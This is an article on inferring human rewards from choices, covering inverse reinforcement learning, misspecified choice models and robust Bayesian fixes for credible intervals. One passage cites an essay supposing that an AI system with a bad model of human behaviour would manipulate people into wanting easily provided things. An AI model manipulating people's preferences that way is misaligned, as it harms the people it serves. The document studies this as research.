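Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. Under the Boltzmann rule, unlimited comparisons between all possible pieces of a route determine the reward of every possible move. Comparisons reveal more if people sometimes make mistakes. If someone always picks the better option, their choices reveal only the order of the options, so a gap of 1 looks the same as a gap of 100. But if they pick it 73% of the time, the gap is 1, provided that β is 1 and the Boltzmann rule is right. Skalse and colleagues warn that these results rely heavily on "the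 precise structure of the decision noise". For example, for the user who picks at random one time in five, the model estimated a weight of 0.78 or 0.61 instead of the true 1.

These ambiguities limit what a convergence theorem can prove about a reward posterior. In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) gave what they describe as the first proof that a posterior from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning concentrates on the equivalence class of the true reward as data grow. Within that class, the prior still determines which reward functions are more probable. The proof also requires the person to choose as the model predicts. Their method learns its choice model from earlier tasks with known rewards, so the new person must choose the same way as the earlier demonstrators.

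Modelling people's impatience more realistically doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies agents whose preference between an earlier and a later outcome can reverse as the dates approach. For agents who foresee their own reversals, behaviour still determines the reward only up to a modified form of potential shaping.

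### Separating preferences from irrationality

The user who takes the healthier route 67% of the time might have a true weight of 1 and undervalue delayed benefits, or might have a true weight of 0.7 and be making no mistake. The choices are the same in both cases. An economist who infers preferences directly from choices would accept the second explanation, and on that view the app's intervals were correct.

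Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's rationality and biases. Observers see only the resulting behaviour, or policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy.

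Watching people in more environments, which can resolve potential shaping, need not help here. A planner can specify a different mistake for every environment. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

and it has no value until the analyst supplies P(p), a prior over planners. The Boltzmann rule with a fixed β is one way to supply it, since it puts all the probability on a single planner.

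The effect of P(p) is easy to see if the fitness app considers only two weights, 1 and 0.7, and two planners, one that counts fitness in full and one that counts it at 0.7. Suppose the weights are equally probable and independent of the planner, and the analyst gives the discounting planner a probability of 20%. Unlimited choices show that the user acts on a weight of exactly 0.7. Two pairs fit:

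| True weight | Planner | Prior probability | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Counts fitness in full | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 80% |
| 1 | Counts fitness at 0.7 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 20% |

The analyst ends up 20% sure that the true weight is 1, which is the prior probability of discounting. A colleague who gave discounting a prior probability of 50% would end up 50% sure.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones. Each explanation pairs a reward with a model of how the person chooses, and they measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it with a short extra step, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the behaviour. In one, the person values nothing and behaves the same way anyway.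 In another, the person gets a reward for every action just for taking it, and so never makes a mistake.

A reasonable account of a person has to contain more information than an absurd one, such as how strongly each bias acts in each situation. For example, it would include how much an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture, based on informal arguments, that reasonable accounts are more complex than absurd ones. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, since one could design a language in which the reasonable account is very short.

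Their argument about opposite rewards is stronger. If a planner and a reward function fit a person's behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward, which describe someone who wants the opposite of everything and always does the opposite of what they want. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens the program, so we can't tell the two accounts apart by their simplicity. The reversed account is the earlier model in which people are most likely to choose what they value least.

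They also cite a worst-case bound on the loss from getting the reward wrong. For any policy, some reward function makes the loss at least half the largest possible loss. This bound covers every conceivable reward function, including ones nobody would attribute to a person, so it is a poor guide to typical losses.

People judge each other's preferences and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. One might be that sincere regret is a sign that a decision was wrong. But these judgements also vary. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which popular answers conflict with standard decision theory.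 Some change their minds after hearing an argument. Asking users whether they undervalue fitness would therefore provide useful evidence, but someone still has to decide how much to trust their answers.

The result doesn't make all planners equally plausible. If an analyst accepts that what people say calmly in advance reflects their values better than what they do on a rainy morning, then data on both can show how much they discount fitness. The choices alone can't show this, so the analyst should state and defend the assumption, just like the prior over rewards.

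*How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, an essay that builds on this result, calls the assumed link between preferences and behaviour a "bridging law". It argues that a prior over preferences is of little use without one, and that an AI system needs a joint prior over rewards and behaviour. It also claims that a system with a bad bridging law would manipulate people into wanting things that are easy to provide. A commenter disputes this, arguing that a system planning with a single joint prior would have no reason to manipulate its own evidence. The commenter agrees, though, that a system that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality would learn the wrong preferences and act on them.

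A joint prior can still be wrong without the data showing it. In the fitness example, the analyst who gives discounting a 20% chance and the colleague who gives it 50% would both pass a prior-drawn test. Both models give this user's behaviour the same overall probability, so even unlimited choices from the user wouldn't favour either model.

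## How far do real people depart from the assumed choice models?

The Boltzmann rule treats every mistake as random noise, but people also make systematic mistakes. The harm to an inferred reward depends more on the kind of mistake than on its size, since some tiny departures from the rule can reverse the inferred ranking of options and some large ones leave it intact. Systematic mistakes distort credible intervals more easily than rankings, because the intervals also depend on the size of each preference.

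### Mistakes that leave the ranking intact

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that has unlimited data but the wrong choice model. Suppose a person turns a true reward R\* into behaviour by a rule g, and the learner assumes a different rule, f. The learner then settles on a reward R′ that explains the behaviour under its own rule:

f(R′) = g(R\*)

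Skalse and Abate compare R′ with R\* by two standards. The weaker standard requires only that the same policies be best under both rewards, and the stricter one requires that both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed choice model | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | A wrong β only |
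| Maximum causal entropy, a close relative | No simple description | A wrong noise weight only |
| Perfect optimality | None | None |

The Boltzmann model does well by the weaker standard. The user from the last section who picks at random one time in five still takes the better option most often, so the inferred reward ranks the best option first in every comparison, even though its magnitudes are wrong. The user who counts fitness at 0.7 sometimes favours the worse option. Offered one unit of fitness or 0.8 units of view, this user takes the view 52% of the time despite valuing the fitness more, and the learner gets the comparison backwards.

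A wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, which is harmless by either standard but can leave credible intervals with almost no coverage. If an analyst assumes that β is 2 when it is really 1, every inferred difference in reward is half its true size. As choices accumulate, the credible intervals narrow around the halved values instead of the true ones.

### How a tiny error can reverse a preference

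In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate treated two rewards as either equivalent or not, so small errors counted the same as large ones. They proved that a learner with the wrong discount factor can't be sure of finding the right policies, but they presumed that a nearly right discount factor would give a nearly right reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between rewards and found that a nearly right discount factor can give a very wrong reward.

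Their distance runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. A distance around 0.5 means the rewards are essentially unrelated. To compute it, they remove the parts of each reward that never affect behaviour, such as potential shaping, scale both rewards to the same length, and halve the gap between them.

It can be proved that under any continuous choice model, including Boltzmann's, two people can behave almost identically and still have rewards about as far apart as the scale allows. For example, suppose one pedestrian takes the quiet street 51% of the time and another takes it 49% of the time. With β at 1, their preferences for quiet are 0.04 and −0.04. Scaling both preferences to the same length hides how nearly indifferent both people are, so the distance between them is 1. An analyst whose choice model is wrong by two percentage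 points could mistake one person for the other.

Getting this preference backwards makes almost no difference to the pedestrian. A posterior's 90% interval would also be reliable at first. After 100 choices it extends 0.33 either side of its centre, so it usually contains both values, and its coverage is 87%. Coverage falls to 65% after 1,000 choices and 1% after 10,000.

A small error in the assumed discount factor can lead a learner to infer a very wrong reward. Suppose a person discounts by a factor of 0.99 per step and doesn't care whether a walk passes through a park. A learner that assumes 0.98 can explain this behaviour with a reward of 980 for entering the park and a loss of 1,000 for leaving it on the next step, because the later loss counts as 980 on entry and the two cancel. At the person's own discount factor the loss counts as 990, so each visit has a net value of −10 under the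 inferred reward. Larger rewards and losses could make this error arbitrarily large, even if the two discount factors differed only in the fifth decimal place. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a learner that is slightly wrong about where actions lead. They also cite a 2009 meta-analysis as an example of how widely estimates of human discounting vary, so a learner is unlikely to have the exact figure.

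Hardly anyone would believe that a real person assigns a reward of 980 to entering a park. Skalse and Abate describe their analysis as worst-case, meaning that a single odd pair of rewards is enough for a model to fail. They add that a learner can still be right with high probability if the true reward probably lies in a set that contains no such pairs. In Bayesian inference, the prior can concentrate probability on such a set. For example, a prior under which a move is usually worth between −2 and 2 gives practically no probability to 980. This protects the learner only to the extent that the prior describes real people accurately.

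### Conditions under which small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they also begin with a worst case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. This person is unusually likely to take the exact actions in the data set. In one example, they multiply the probability by a billion inside a narrow window around the observed action, and only for certain rewards. They consider this unrealistic, because a real person who often takes one action would also sometimes take very similar ones.

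Their main theorem excludes such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. It requires the log-probability of every action to curve downwards, at a rate of at least c, as the reward parameters move in any direction. Then

average of (inferred − true)² ≤ (2/c) × KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed choices from the actual ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters.

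We can test the theorem on the user who counts fitness at 0.7, for whom the divergence is 0.0096. If weights can range only from −1 to 1, c is about 0.11, and by the theorem the inferred weight is off by at most 0.42. The actual error is 0.30.

Hong and colleagues' result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's because the two rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, but for the learner in the park example countless rewards fitted equally well, so the log-probability didn't curve downwards in the directions between them. Hong and colleagues also measure error by the plain distance between parameters, which is only 0.08 for the two nearly indifferent pedestrians. Their bound is an average over data sets for the true reward, whereas Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward.

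Skalse and Abate object that strong log-concavity is "rather opaque" and that nobody has shown whether it usually holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails, and warn that anyone who trusts the bound in such a case risks "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it". Their theorem seems more relevant to a model with a few weights on known features. The pessimistic results matter more for a map with a separate reward for every move, where the data leave many combinations of rewards undetermined.

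Even the hopeful theorem doesn't protect coverage. It limits the error of the estimate, but this limit stays the same as choices accumulate, while the credible interval keeps shrinking. For a single weight and a small error, the Bernstein–von Mises approximation gives

bias ÷ posterior standard deviation ≈ √(2n × KL)

where n is the number of choices. The bias reaches one standard deviation, the point at which coverage of a 90% interval is down to 74%, when n × KL is one half. For coverage to stay above 74% through 1,000 choices, the divergence would have to be below 0.0005. A model that predicts 73% would then have to be within about 1.4 percentage points of the truth.

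Hong and colleagues tested their theorem on simulated people in gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft. The simulated people were short-sighted, underestimated how often they would slip, misjudged the power of the engines, or were still learning to fly. In every case, the error in the inferred reward shrank along with the error in the choice model. But the learner had to infer only one number, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad, so the ambiguities that Skalse and Abate describe could hardly arise.

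### Options the person never considered

A choice model also has to specify which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

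Suppose the robot considers two kinds of shopper equally likely. One values the cheap packet 2 points above the flashy one, and the other values the flashy one 2 points above the cheap one. With β = 1, the robot is 88% sure that the shopper prefers flashy packets after one purchase of the flashy packet, and 99.8% sure after three. The correct probability is still 50%, because the shopper saw only the flashy packet each time, so the purchases reveal nothing about which one they prefer.

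Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors into five classes, according to how the robot's assumed set of options overlaps with the real one and whether the person had access to the best option. They simulated each class 24 times across four gridworlds, with randomly chosen sets. The median loss was zero in every class, so the error usually didn't change the robot's plan enough to matter. The mean loss was highest, at 2.06, when the person lacked access to the best option and the robot's set only partly overlapped with theirs. One case in that class reached 24.7, while no other class had a mean above 0.23. In that class, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

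In the simulations, the robot's posterior was usually too narrow, and so overconfident, when it assumed too few options but included the best one, and too wide when it assumed too many. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) proved the reverse, that assuming too many options makes a robot overconfident and assuming too few makes it cautious.

The proof depends on a simplification. Jonnavittula and Losey assume for the analysis that people always pick their best option, in which case an extra option can only rule rewards out. With a finite β, it can push the posterior either way. In the example from the first section, a pedestrian who keeps to the pavement is careful with a probability of 77%. Now suppose the robot wrongly believes that the pedestrian also considered a third route:

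| Imagined third route | Value to a careful pedestrian | Value to a hurried one | Posterior for "careful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 77% |
| Covered arcade | 3 | 0 | 55% |
| Muddy shortcut | −5 | 3 | 95% |

A careful pedestrian would probably have taken the arcade, so not taking it is evidence against "careful", while not taking the shortcut is evidence against "hurried". An analyst who knows only that the assumed set is too large therefore can't tell whether the interval is too narrow or too wide.

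The two papers also give opposite advice. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, because this did less damage on average in their simulations. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a small one, because its worst case is milder. A robot that assumes far too few options learns nothing beyond its prior, whereas one that assumes too many can become certain of the wrong reward. In Jonnavittula and Losey's example, an inexperienced user steers a robot arm with a joystick and can't avoid spilling most of a cup of coffee. A robot that assumes the user could have held the cup upright concludes that they wanted to spill it.

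The advice to assume few options seems safer for intervals, because an interval that stays close to the prior is less likely to exclude the truth than one that has narrowed around an error. Waiting for users to demonstrate everything they can do is too slow. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that a user with two possible movements and a β of 5 has at most a 29% chance of showing the worse one at least once in 50 demonstrations. Their robot instead compares each demonstration with simpler and noisier versions of that demonstration. They report that this recovered people's goals better than existing methods in simulations and in a user study.

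### Evidence from human participants

Some human errors are so systematic that no value of β can account for them. In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) recounts that most people pick the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. The Boltzmann rule never predicts that most people will choose the worse of two options, because even at β = 0 they split evenly. A learner that assumes the rule will therefore infer that people value the wrong answer more.

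Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human data and data generated from the standard choice models. A detectable difference can still be too small to matter, so it is more useful to know how human behaviour affects the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues pooled flights from 10 people who played Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity, and when the landing pad was off to one side, they often crashed before they had moved far enough across. A learner that infers the pad's position by assuming competent flying would therefore tend to place it too close to the middle. Hong and colleagues then gave the learner a series of models that mixed near-perfect flying with the imitation program in different proportions. The error in the inferred position shrank as the imitation program's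 share grew, and no small error in the model produced a very inaccurate estimate.

This is encouraging, but part of the result was inevitable because, at the human end of the scale, the learner's model was the same program that had produced the behaviour. The informative finding is that the estimate kept improving on the way to that end. The imitation program also pools 10 players, so it can't show how much they differ.

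A much larger data set shows differences between people. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) analyses 42,306 comparisons of chatbot answers from PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Its model gives everyone the same reward function but lets β depend on personal characteristics. β can be negative for people who tend to prefer the answer with the lower reward.

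| Characteristic | Difference in β from the baseline group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Male | 0.053 | 0.050 to 0.057 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they use language models directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

Liu and colleagues interpret these figures as differences in rationality. But the model has only one reward function, so any difference in taste shows up as a difference in rationality. If people in their twenties want shorter answers than everyone else, the model will estimate them to be less rational.

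The intervals are probably also too narrow. Liu and colleagues treat the comparisons as independent, although each person made about 28 of them on average. If any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the intervals should be about twice as wide.

If people differ in β, a model with a single β can estimate the average person's values almost correctly but get each individual's wrong. Suppose two users both value a feature at 1, but one has a β of 0.5 and the other a β of 1.5, and the analyst assumes a β of 1 for both. Pooling their choices gives an estimated value of 0.94, but analysing them separately gives 0.5 for the first user and 1.5 for the second. After 100 choices from each, the 90% intervals from the separate analyses contain the true value only about 30% of the time.

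None of the works cited here measured how often a reward posterior's credible intervals contain the true rewards of real people. Hong and colleagues measured the error of a single best estimate. Liu and colleagues measured coverage, but for confidence intervals rather than a posterior, and with data simulated from their own choice model. Between 92% and 96% of their 95% intervals contained the truth. They couldn't repeat the check on the 1,500 real people because nobody knows their true rewards. To know them, an experimenter would have to assign them.

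Liu and colleagues could test whether the intervals help a system choose between answers. They picked the answer with the highest lower confidence limit instead of the highest estimate. This cautious rule won 17 of 20 comparisons, though mostly by a few per cent or less. A separate reward model scored the results, so this isn't direct evidence of what people prefer.

### Correcting for bias in simulated answers

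Horter and colleagues propose lowering β for individual comparisons that look biased. A language model judges how likely the chosen answer is to reflect a cognitive bias, and the learner uses that judgement to set the comparison's β between 0 and 1. An answer that avoids the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem therefore gets more weight than one that commits it.

The annotators in this study were simulated. Horter and colleagues took questions designed to trigger known biases and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and counted how often the language model gave the unbiased answer on 2,900 test questions covering 29 biases.

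| Training | Unbiased answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Same β for every comparison | under 2% |
| β adjusted for each comparison | 67.6% |

It made no difference whether the fixed β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, as expected, because a constant β can't change which answer the labels favour. If three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the unbiased one, the learner prefers the unbiased answer only if its label has more than three times the β of the others.

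How well the method works depends on how often the judge recognises the bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, the share was at most one point higher. On a smaller data set with 21 test questions, the method reached 49%, compared with 9–10% for a fixed β.

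These effects are large, but the researchers chose how often the simulated annotators were biased, and every question had a known right answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding what people say they prefer risks paternalism. That risk is small for probability questions like the Linda problem, but greater when a judge has to decide whether someone's preference for a short, blunt answer is a bias or a taste. The study didn't compute posteriors, so it doesn't show whether adjusting β would improve coverage.

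### People who are still learning what they like

All the choice models so far assume that people already know their own rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who don't, such as someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. Its results are theorems and involve no participants.

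The first assumption is only that the person's average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then identify the best option by predicting whatever the person chose last. This loses at most one point more in total than the person's own mistakes do. But no method can reliably determine how much better the best option is. Someone who quickly settles on thrillers may behave the same way whether they find comedies slightly worse or unbearable.

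An observer can learn more if the person follows the Boltzmann rule using their current estimate of each reward, and these estimates approach the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows β can then recover the rewards, up to a constant, from how often the person chooses each option. The observer's average error shrinks to zero over time.

An estimate that converges on the truth can still have intervals that miss it. Suppose someone's true preference for thrillers over comedies is 1, but at their t-th choice their own estimate is still too low by 1/t^(1/4). This is slow learning, but the theorem allows it. An analyst who treats all the choices as coming from a settled preference, with β known to be 1, gets these results:

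| Choices | Typical estimate | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.87 | below 0.01% |

The estimate improves at every step, but the interval shrinks faster than the error. Coverage would recover to 90% only if the error in the person's own estimate shrank faster than 1/√t.

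## Can robust Bayesian methods restore honest intervals?

Robust Bayesian methods can restore coverage, but whether the data alone are enough depends on the error. If an interval has the right centre but the wrong width, the variation in the data is enough to correct it. If an undetected bias has moved the centre, the analyst has to widen the interval or model the bias, and both require an assumption about how large the bias could be.

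### Reporting a range of posteriors

An analyst who doesn't trust a single prior can use a whole set of priors and report how much their posteriors differ. The statistician James Berger studied a set known as the ε-contamination class:

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

Here π₀ is the analyst's preferred prior, q can be any distribution at all, and ε is the share of the prior that the analyst is unsure about. The lowest posterior probability that any of these priors gives to an interval C is

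(1 − ε) m₀ P₀(C) / [(1 − ε) m₀ + εL]

where m₀ is the probability density of the data under π₀, P₀(C) is the ordinary posterior probability of C, and L is the highest likelihood of any value outside C. The lowest probability occurs when q puts everything on the best-fitting value outside the interval.

In the normal example with one reading and ε = 0.1, the usual 90% interval has a posterior probability between 83% and 91% after a reading of 0, and between 36% and 96% after a reading of 3, depending on q. The wider range is a warning for users with extreme preferences, whom the ordinary interval tends to miss. With enough readings from one person, all the posteriors settle on the same value, because every prior in the class allows for the true value.

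They don't settle on the same value if the choices can't separate a value from a bias. In the route-planner example, the choices revealed only s = v + b, the quiet street's value plus the pull of its first place in the list, and the prior for b had a mean of 0. Suppose the analyst now lets that mean, m, be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6. With unlimited choices, the posterior for v has a standard deviation of 0.20 and

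mean = (s − m) / 1.04

For a user with v = 0 and b = 0.6, s is 0.6 and the posterior mean ranges from 0 to 1.15. Each 90% interval extends 0.32 on either side of its mean, so the combined interval runs from −0.32 to 1.48. It contains the true value of 0, which the single-prior interval of 0.25 to 0.90 missed. If real biases vary between people with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the combined interval contains the true value for 88% of people, compared with 42% for the single-prior interval.

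The combined interval is 1.8 wide, over half the width of the prior's own 90% interval, and no further choices from this list will shrink it. It also depends on the limits the analyst set for m. If everyone has a bias of 1, the interval misses the truth for 95% of people.

Macroeconomists have a similar problem when their data can't fully separate the effects of supply and demand on inflation. In 2021, Giacomini and Kitagawa proposed keeping one prior for whatever the data can determine, which is s in this example, and allowing every possible prior for the rest. *Sign Restrictions and Supply-demand Decompositions of Inflation* (2026) describes the calculation. The analyst draws many values of s from its posterior and finds the identified set for each one. The 90% robust credible interval then runs from the 5th percentile of the sets' lower ends to the 95th percentile of their upper ends.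 Under every prior the method allows, this interval has a posterior probability of at least 90%.

If the analyst assumes only that the bias is between −0.6 and 0.6, the robust interval for the same user is typically as follows:

| Choices | 90% robust credible interval for v |
|---|---|
| 100 | −0.34 to 1.54 |
| 1,000 | −0.11 to 1.31 |
| Unlimited | 0 to 1.2 |

*SVARs with breaks* (2024) reports that Giacomini and Kitagawa proved that the range of posterior means converges to the identified set, or to the smallest interval containing it if the set has gaps. *Identification and Inference Under Narrative Restrictions* (2021) adds that, under certain conditions, the robust region covers the whole identified set with its stated probability in large samples. This guarantee doesn't automatically hold when the assumptions that define the set depend on the data.

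*Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) uses a related construction for people who plan ahead, a setting close to inverse reinforcement learning. It takes a credible set for the choice probabilities and collects every parameter value compatible with any probabilities in that set. If the credible set has 90% coverage, the set of parameter values has at least 90% coverage, provided the assumed limits are right.

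### Correcting the width

For the user whose mood affected whole sessions of answers, the 90% interval was centred correctly but was only half as wide as it should have been, so its coverage was 59%. The analyst can measure the missing variation by comparing sessions.

A sandwich-adjusted posterior does this directly by replacing the ordinary posterior with a normal distribution that has the same centre, θ̂, and the sandwich covariance V⁻¹DV⁻¹/n. *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix* (2013) proves that this generally leads to lower average losses in large samples when the aim is to infer the pseudo-true value. In small samples the covariance estimate can be poor, so Hoff and Wakefield propose a version that averages over the uncertainty in that estimate and can include prior information about the parameter.

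Bagging reaches a similar result by resampling. Huggins and Miller (2023), in *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors*, draw observations at random from the data, with replacement, until they have a new data set of the same size. They compute the ordinary posterior for it, repeat the process B times and average the results:

bagged posterior = (1/B) Σ_b P(θ | resampled data set b)

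The variance of the bagged posterior is the average variance of the separate posteriors plus the variance of their means. In large samples this comes to

V⁻¹/n + V⁻¹DV⁻¹/n

The second term is the real sampling variance, so the bagged posterior can't be overconfident about the pseudo-true value. If the model is right, the two terms are equal and the interval is wider than necessary, with 98% coverage instead of 90%. In the mood example, coverage is 93%. The analyst has to resample whole sessions, because resampling single answers would break up the correlation that caused the problem.

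Huggins and Miller illustrate the benefit with six data sets of 100 readings each. The model is fitted with an assumed standard deviation of 1, but the true value is 5. Five of the six ordinary 95% intervals miss the true mean, while all six bagged intervals contain it.

They also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the truth. If two 90% intervals come from independent data sets and each has 90% coverage, both contain the truth at least 81% of the time, so they must overlap at least that often. An analyst could split users' sessions into two halves and count the overlaps. In the mood example, ordinary intervals would overlap only 76% of the time, which would show that their coverage is below 90%.

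The check does not detect the error for the user who gives fitness a true weight of 1 but counts it at 0.7 when choosing. Both halves of this user's data give intervals centred near 0.7, and these overlap 98% of the time. Huggins and Miller acknowledge that overlap is necessary but not sufficient, since a method that always returned the same interval would pass.

### Giving the choices less weight

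A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1:

P_α(R | D) ∝ P(D | R)^α × P(R)

At α = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at α = 0 the posterior equals the prior. In *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations*, Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2021) prove that in large samples the exponent changes only the posterior's width. Its centre stays the same, and its variance is what αn observations would normally give.

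Tempering leaves the centre of the posterior at 0.7, whereas halving the assumed β in the Boltzmann rule moves it, because the analyst then needs a weight of 1.4 to explain the same choices.

For the user who undervalues fitness, the interval therefore has to be wide enough to reach from about 0.7 to the true weight of 1. The estimate has a standard error of 0.067 after 1,000 choices. For 90% coverage, the interval must extend 0.3 + 1.28 × 0.067 = 0.39 on each side, where the ordinary interval extends only 0.11. Width is proportional to 1/√α, so α must be (0.11/0.39)², or about 0.08. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

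| Choices | α needed | αn | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 37 | 0.7 ± 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 82 | 0.7 ± 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 114 | 0.7 ± 0.33 |
| Unlimited | approaches 0 | 136 | 0.7 ± 0.30 |

A fixed exponent would only delay the failure, since the interval would still shrink to a point. The exponent has to fall as choices accumulate, so that ten thousand count as no more than about 136 choices.

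Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, build this into the method. Ordinary Bayesian inference conditions on the model having produced exactly the observed data. Miller and Dunson instead suppose that the model produced some ideal data, and that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version. They measure the corruption by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and give its size an exponential prior with mean 1/k. The resulting coarsened posterior is approximately a tempered posterior with exponent

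α = 1 / (1 + n/k)

The effective number of observations, αn, can then never exceed k.

They illustrate this with a test of whether a coin is fair when corruption has shifted the observed rate of heads to 51%. As tosses accumulate, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is biased approaches 1. A coarsened posterior designed to tolerate shifts of about two percentage points (k = 1,250) continues to favour a fair coin. When the observed rate is 56%, the coarsened posterior also favours a biased coin once there are enough tosses.

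Coarsening can also keep spurious structure out of a model. In another of their examples, the data come from two groups whose shapes differ slightly from the assumed normal curve. The ordinary posterior adds more and more groups as the data grow, while the coarsened one settles on two. An analyst sorting users into types by their preferences could likewise end up with too many types.

The divergence between the fitness user's choices and those of someone who counts fitness in full is 0.0096. An analyst who expects a divergence of this size sets k to 104 and gets coverage of 81% after both 100 and 1,000 choices, and 98% after 10,000. An analyst who expects a tenth of that divergence gets 2% coverage after 1,000 choices. Neither analyst can tell from the choices which of them is right.

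### Choosing the exponent from the data

SafeBayes, the method that Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) test in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, picks the exponent by how well the posterior predicts:

1. List some candidate exponents, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.
2. For each exponent, go through the observations in order. Before each one, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier observations only.
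3. Score each parameter value by −log of the probability it gave to the next observation, and average this loss over the tempered posterior.
4. Add up the average losses, and choose the exponent with the lowest total.

In the third step, SafeBayes scores each model separately and then averages the scores. Ordinary Bayesian scoring averages the predictions before taking the logarithm, so a posterior spread over many poor models can score well because their errors cancel. Scoring each model separately penalises such a posterior.

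In one experiment, the true relationship was a flat line. Half of the data points lay exactly on it and the other half were noisy, but the model assumed equal noise everywhere. With 100 points and polynomials of degree up to 50 available, the ordinary posterior fitted spurious curves. SafeBayes set the exponent to about 0.4 and predicted well.

Grünwald and van Ommen explain that SafeBayes chooses a small exponent only when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. For the fitness user, the posterior concentrates quickly on 0.7 and predicts the choices as well as any model could. SafeBayes would therefore leave the exponent near 1, and coverage after 1,000 choices would stay near 0.2%.

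Even when the centre is right, good prediction doesn't guarantee good coverage. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, compared SafeBayes with three other ways to choose the exponent. In a simple normal model with more noise than assumed, the coverage of SafeBayes's 95% intervals dropped as the mismatch grew. Syring and Martin's method kept coverage at 95% by resampling the data many times and adjusting the exponent until 95% of the resulting intervals contained the estimate from the original data.

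No exponent solved Wu and Martin's hardest problem, which resembles reward inference from yes-or-no choices. Patients report whether a treatment helped, and the analyst infers the smallest improvement they notice. The analyst assumes a logistic curve, as the Bradley–Terry model does, but the real curve has a different shape. When the assumed curve was badly wrong, all four methods had poor coverage. Even when it was only mildly wrong, coverage worsened as the sample grew, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

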